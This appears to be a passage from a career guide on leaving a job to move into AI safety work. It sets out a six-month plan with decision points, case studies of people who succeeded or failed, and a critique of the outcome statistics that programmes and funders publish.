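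A reasonable compromise is to do the first project alone but with a weekly call, and a later one with a collaborator. The call doesn't have to be with a senior researcher, because another career changer can also ask about a lack of progress.

### A six-month plan for a software engineer

Suppose the engineer has done the weekend trial and the BlueDot course, has arranged six months off and wants to build evaluations. Her plan follows Nanda's advice to spend at most a month on basics before moving to projects.

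| Month | Work | Result by the end of the month |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (weeks 1–4) | Two weeks on gaps in machine learning, then start reproducing a published evaluation | The evaluation runs on one open model |
| 2 (weeks 5–8) | Publish the reproduction in week 6; start on a question the original paper left open | Public code and a short write-up |
| 3 (weeks 9–13) | Finish the second study by week 12 and send it to two researchers | A revised write-up that answers their criticisms |
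| 4 (weeks 14–17) | Build a new evaluation with a collaborator; send ten applications | A working draft and the first replies |
| 5 (weeks 18–22) | Publish the joint project in week 18; interviews and work tests | Two people who can act as references |
| 6 (weeks 23–26) | More applications; contact the old employer and former colleagues | An offer, or a job search ready to begin |

Before the break begins, she writes down what each result will mean, because by week 12 she will have strong motives to interpret a weak result generously.

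| Decision | Continue | Change role | Stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Week 6: reproduction | She matched the original result or can explain the difference, and has a question she wants to test next | She finished, but enjoyed only one part, such as building the tools or explaining the result | After four full-time weeks she has no working version and no wish to fix it |
| Week 12: her own study | At least one researcher would use the result or suggests a next step | Readers praise the code or the writing but see little point in the question | Both readers find basic errors, and she doesn't want to do another study |
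| Week 18: joint project and ten applications | An employer has taken her past the first screening, or a researcher wants to work with her again | Only applications for another kind of role are getting anywhere | No application has passed the first screening, and nobody wants to continue working with her |

The thresholds are illustrative, and she should ask the person who criticises her plan whether they are too lenient. If a result falls between two columns, she can take two more weeks, but only once. Changing role means choosing a new target and doing one short project for it, rather than starting a new curriculum. An engineer who enjoyed building the tools might look at research engineering, and one who preferred explaining the result might try a policy memo.

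An engineer who ends her break and returns to the job market at week 6 instead of week 26 gets her salary back 20 weeks sooner. At the earlier example's take-home pay of $105,000 a year, that is worth about $40,000.

### Setting the stop date

The plan's stop date is the last day of week 26. The engineer then starts looking for work in her old field unless she has a job offer, a place on a programme with a start date, or somebody willing to fund or supervise her next project. Feeling that she is making progress doesn't count, because she will probably feel that way whether or not she is.

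One forum writer who took a year off recommends a stricter limit, which is to return to the job market in less than four to six months, and certainly in under twelve, unless someone else is excited about substantive progress made during the break. The advice comes with a warning that it is based on one person's experience in a different economy. A guide for aspiring AI safety research engineers says to expect study and job hunting to take about a year, depending on background.

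The two estimates are compatible if part of the year comes before the break. Three months of evening study, six months off and a three-month job search add up to twelve months, only nine of them without pay. That also keeps the CV gap below the twelve months or so at which hiring experiments found a clear penalty. Six months may not be enough for someone who starts from nothing on the first day of the break. She would do better to postpone leaving and study for longer in the evenings than to plan for a full year without pay.

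Extending the break is tempting when an application is still open. A fair rule is to allow one extension of at most four weeks, and only for a scheduled event, such as a final interview. It would cost her about $8,000 in lost pay, and she can apply for jobs in her old field while she waits.

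## What people who took a break report

Jay Bailey's situation in 2022 was close to that of the invented engineer in the six-month plan. He had worked as a software engineer for three and a half years, and his only machine-learning experience was half of an online course. In *Reflections on my 5-month alignment upskilling grant*, he says he offered the LTFF a choice of paying him 50%, 75% or 100% of what he earned as a contractor. The fund gave him 75%, plus money for tutors and computing.

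Bailey planned 25 hours of concentrated work a week and managed about 20, ranging from 15 in his worst weeks to 30 in his best. A study plan that assumes 40 such hours a week probably assumes about twice as many as is realistic.

He had also expected to need a full course in linear algebra before touching PyTorch, a software library for building neural networks. After asking people at the labs where he hoped to work, he dropped many such prerequisites and learned the mathematics alongside the programming. He spent the first couple of months on reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards. Then he saw that the field was moving towards language models, and switched to transformers, the networks behind them. He had time to switch because his plan had set some aside for a subfield he would choose later. He doubts he would have got into SERI MATS, as MATS was then called, without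 the switch.

Bailey wrote his account a few days after the invitation, when he still had no job in the field. In a much later post, he said he expected to join Australia's new AI safety institute and was waiting for a security clearance. So he stayed in the field, although the grant first led to another temporary place.

Bryce Cai, one of the four past recipients whom Coefficient Giving profiles, abandoned his study plan. He had co-founded a startup that made computational biology tools easier to use. The grant was meant to cover three to six months of introductory AI safety projects, but SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, offered him an internship. There he built tests of how well AI agents can use biology tools to design proteins, and the internship became a full-time job.

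Cai estimates that without the grant his move would have taken several months longer. If he is right, the grant sped up a career change he would have made anyway. The other three recipients also did more than study on their own. One took a master's degree, another combined part-time study with internships, and a lawyer spent two six-month periods at research institutes.

### Breaks that did not lead to a job

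The forum writer who recommends a strict limit on breaks quit a job in 2017 and roughly followed a machine-learning curriculum that Dario Amodei, now head of Anthropic, had described on a podcast. Several people, including an adviser at 80,000 Hours, looked at the plan first. After a year of study, the writer had applied to OpenAI, the research organisation Ought and perhaps two others, and had received no offers. By then the writer was too burned out to apply for ordinary machine-learning jobs and went back to web development. A startup offered the possibility of some machine-learning work later, but the job was a poor fit.

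The writer counts the attempt as a failure and now advises others to apply for funding early, protect their savings and avoid working alone. But three or four applications are very few. Someone with a 10% chance at each of four employers would get no offer about two times in three.

*I'm leaving AI alignment* (rmoehn, 2020) describes Richard Moehn's four years of trying to work in AI alignment. He did research as a student in Japan, worked part-time to support himself, and received nine months of funding from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. He had decided he needed $5,000 a month. When the funding ended, he applied to two funds, including the LTFF, and both turned him down.

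Moehn gives several reasons for leaving. He doubted his results were good enough to persuade Christiano to continue. He had a bachelor's degree and was competing with people who had much more training in mathematics and research. He also lived in Kagoshima, far from the main research centres, and didn't want to move his family. AI Safety Camp, a research programme, accepted him and chose his proposal for a team, but he couldn't find the money to take part.

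His explanation of what went wrong kept changing. Within two weeks of publishing the post, he added that his biggest mistake had been to pursue results and jobs before learning the basics. Nine months later, he thought that starting with projects might have been fine if he had stayed in one area. He also wondered whether he should have chosen programming languages, which already interested him. These explanations suggest different plans, which is a reason to be careful about treating any one of them as the lesson of his case.

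Moehn did learn something about his fit for research. He found it satisfying that he could tell whether his software worked, but he doubted that his research was useful. He decided to look for work in software, operations or management.

Another former developer took a longer route than a break and did a master's degree in international affairs in Canada, paid for by scholarships. They had a first-class philosophy degree from Oxford and five years in software, and wanted to help machine-learning researchers and policymakers understand each other. The master's led to a government internship and regular conversations with a senior official, for whom they summarised safety research every couple of weeks.

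The graduate then applied for every government job that sounded related to technology policy, and to the organisations connected with the International AI Safety Report that were hiring. In 2026, a year after the internship ended, the graduate had not had a single interview. In a postmortem, the graduate blames a shortage of jobs in Canada and a lack of hard policy experience. Researchers and officials had said the graduate sounded very well qualified, but they weren't deciding whom to interview.

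### When the trial changed the aim

A 36-year-old iOS engineer began his break after being made redundant, with severance pay and savings. He took a short training course in Oxford, where he was often the weaker partner in programming exercises, and then slowed down to learn the fundamentals. While applying to SPAR, he noticed he was struggling to get excited about reading and writing papers. He also had only 12 months for the whole transition, and SPAR would have meant spending three of them on one narrow topic.

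He then applied to about half a dozen fellowships and courses. Six selection tests required him to write about research papers, and he enjoyed only one. He stopped applying for new fellowships and turned to programming projects, open-source work and careers outside AI safety. Writing an essay for a selection panel is only partly like doing research, and he expected to learn more from projects. But he had learned something useful about his tastes from the tests before committing to a long programme.

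For one urban planning consultant, the change of aim led to a job. He was 57 in 2023 and had last applied for a job in 1994. He never took a full break, because his firm reduced his workload, but he spent about 740 hours on the transition between late 2023 and December 2024. He first looked for work in philanthropy and operations. When the search dragged on, he joined a programme for people starting AI safety organisations. He had been reluctant to join because he wanted to find a job, not create one.

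Through that programme he met a small research group and spent six months as its part-time, unpaid chief operating officer. In the first four months of 2025 he applied for 27 jobs, took seven work tests and had eight interviews with five organisations. In June 2025 he became operations director at MATS. He counted 50 rejections in all, so about 2% of his applications succeeded. That is below the 2.5% at which the engineer in the earlier example breaks even, but he gave up much less by continuing than she would.

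He noticed afterwards that he'd already had the skills he offered MATS before he started. Over his two years, he had gained knowledge of the field and contacts in it who could vouch for him. Two of the three references he gathered during the transition came from the programme he had hesitated to join.

| Case | Money | Time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bailey, software engineer | LTFF grant | Five months, with more owed | Research programme; later expected to join a government institute |
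| Cai, startup founder | Coefficient Giving grant | Three to six months planned | Internship, then a job |
| Web developer, 2017 | Apparently savings | One year | Returned to web development |
| Moehn, computer science graduate | Part-time work, then private funding | Four years | Left the field |
| Developer turned policy student | Scholarships | A master's degree and a year afterwards | No interviews |
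| iOS engineer | Severance pay and savings | 12 months available | Turned away from research |
| Planning consultant | Part-time work | About 18 months | Operations director at MATS |

### Who can afford a long search

Interviews from 2026 suggest that long searches are common among experienced people too. The interviewers spoke to 18 professionals trying to enter AI safety and seven people involved in hiring. Thirteen professionals, with an average of 15 years' experience, called the move into the field the most complicated career change they had made. At least three had left stable, well-paid jobs while supporting families.

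One senior candidate went through eight hiring stages over eight months for a job managing a small team, which is longer than a six-month break. Three interviewees won transition grants or paid fellowships, but seven came to feel they couldn't keep investing in the move. Most of the professionals came forward after the interviewers' first article about problems in AI safety hiring, so frustrated applicants may be overrepresented. The interviewers also did not separate people who had succeeded from those still looking.

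In *Experience of a 'generalist' transitioning into AI safety in 2026*, Marais (2026) describes looking for AI safety work without taking a full career break. She is a freelance web designer who spent six months treating her paid work as a side project while she redesigned websites, unpaid, for two AI safety organisations. By June she had promising leads but no contract. She also worries that organisations can exploit people who care about the cause and need unpaid work to enter the field.

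In reply, another career changer asked whether the system selects people who can afford long uncertainty over those who could contribute most. Her mentor was leaving the field because of family obligations and the need for an income. Someone else suggested that this selection might be partly appropriate, since the field depends on a small number of donors and its jobs are uncertain anyway. But you can tell little from a person's savings about how well they tolerate uncertainty, and nothing about how good they are at the work. The cases above fit her concern. The planning consultant credits family support, financial flexibility and the lack of a deadline, while Moehn had to give up a place he had already won.

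A long search can also be hard on a person's health, though the best-known figures on distress are not about career breaks. 80,000 Hours' *Spencer Greenberg on staying sane while trying to save the world* reports a 2026 survey of about 80 people working on AI safety, animal welfare and other high-impact causes. Of these, 68% had difficulty switching off from work, 59% reported burnout and 45% had considered cutting back or leaving. *Mental health challenges in the AI safety ecosystem seem…* (Hazell, 2026) adds that few respondents appeared to have clinical anxiety or depression, and that chronic strain was more typical.

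The respondents were volunteers, apparently recruited through a call by Greenberg's organisation, Clearer Thinking, for people's experience of the "psychological challenges" of such work. That wording probably attracted people who had faced some. There was no comparison group from other professions. The figures are a reason to ask about workload and management before accepting a job, but they can't show whether a break makes burnout more or less likely.

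Some people also start a break exhausted. The developer who went into policy was extremely burned out from coding and was delighted to feel good at something again during the degree. That feeling came partly from leaving the old job and partly from being among the strongest students in quantitative subjects, so it could not show whether anyone in AI policy would hire them.

### Results for whole cohorts

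Estimating how often breaks succeed would require results for everyone who took one, including those who never wrote about it. The closest evidence from a funder's portfolio is Sempere's (2021) outside review of early LTFF grants, *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees*. Sempere searched online for the results of 23 grants worth about $804,000 and judged each against what one might have expected of it.

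| Outcome | Grants |
|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 |
| As successful as expected | 5 |
| Less successful than hoped | 3 |
| Unsuccessful | 3 |
| Very little information | 6 |

By this count, 11 of the 23 grants (48%) met or exceeded expectations. If the six unknown grants all went well, the share would be 74%. Sempere's own summary gives a lower success rate of 30 to 40%. These figures depend on what counts as success and are affected by missing information, since some grantees who seemed to have produced nothing had unpublished work. The grants also paid for things like educational videos and a community centre in Moscow, so none of these percentages is a success rate for career breaks.

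Training programmes publish more figures, but these are hard to interpret. Thomas-Walters (2026) audited 17 programmes in *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* Only two gave a response rate for the survey behind their results, and none compared participants with similar people who had not taken part. BlueDot, for example, advertised that 25% of its graduates found "impactful roles" within six months, but did not define the term or say how many graduates it had counted.

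Clay's *Where do AI safety fellows go?* covers 647 current participants and alumni of nine fellowships and estimates that about 80% work in AI safety. Clay found them through LinkedIn and thinks they make up between a third and a half of all alumni. People who have left the field have less reason to list the fellowship, so the estimate may be too high. At worst, if nobody missing from the data works in AI safety, the true share would be between 27% and 40%. Some of those who remain in the field are in temporary positions, since 11% went on to another fellowship.

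MATS surveyed its alumni in 2025 and received 123 responses. In most of its recent cohorts, at least 90% of respondents reported working at an AI safety organisation, but MATS treats the results as an upper bound on its impact because engaged and successful alumni were more likely to answer. A commenter on Hazell's post cites a weaker result for 18 MATS fellows who had gone on to a funded extension. Five months after it ended, a third were doing independent research, 22% were in PhD programmes, about 17% worked at established organisations and 17% were unemployed. The unemployed group was only three people, but all three had already passed a competitive selection process.

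Even a complete count would not show how many people would have entered the field anyway. Thomas-Walters points out that 30% of MATS alumni said they would have taken part without a stipend, and people that motivated may well have found another way in. She proposes comparing applicants who narrowly got a place with those who narrowly missed one. The two groups should be similar in ability, so any later difference in their careers would mostly be due to the programme. Individual cohorts are small, so several programmes would have to pool their data.

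Funders could make the same comparison for transition grants. BlueDot may ask grantees for an update after the grant ends, but its grant page doesn't include how many of the 84 found work. The announcement of the LTFF's closure didn't include this figure for LTFF grantees either. MacKinlay's request that employers publish their success rates applies equally to funders.

### What the cases can still tell a reader

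Without such figures, counting success stories is misleading. If only 5% of BlueDot's grants had led to jobs, it would still have four good stories to publish. Voluntary posts have a similar problem, because nobody knows whether people who succeed are more likely to write one than people who fail. Suppose 200 people take a break and 60 succeed. If 20% of those who succeed and 5% of those who fail write about it, readers will find 12 successes and seven failures, so a true success rate of 30% will look like 63%. If those rates are reversed, it will look like 10%.

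The cases are more useful for seeing how a break leads to a job. Existing skills seem to matter a great deal. Cai's internship drew on his background in computational biology, and the consultant's new job drew on decades of running organisations. Moehn and the policy graduate, by contrast, were competing in areas where they had little experience. Similarly, Sempere saw that the LTFF grantees seemed to perform significantly better when they had already done the kind of work they applied to do.

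The failed attempts in these accounts also lasted longer than Bailey's and Cai's, but this is weak evidence that short breaks work better, because people who find a job stop searching while the others continue.

Both the people who succeeded and those who failed got advice and encouragement. Bailey and the web developer both had their plans checked, and the policy graduate heard plenty of praise. Bailey, Cai and the consultant each got a place, an internship or responsibility for real work from someone who had seen what they could do. An offer to do more work is better evidence of fit than a compliment, but it may not be enough, since the policy graduate also got an internship.
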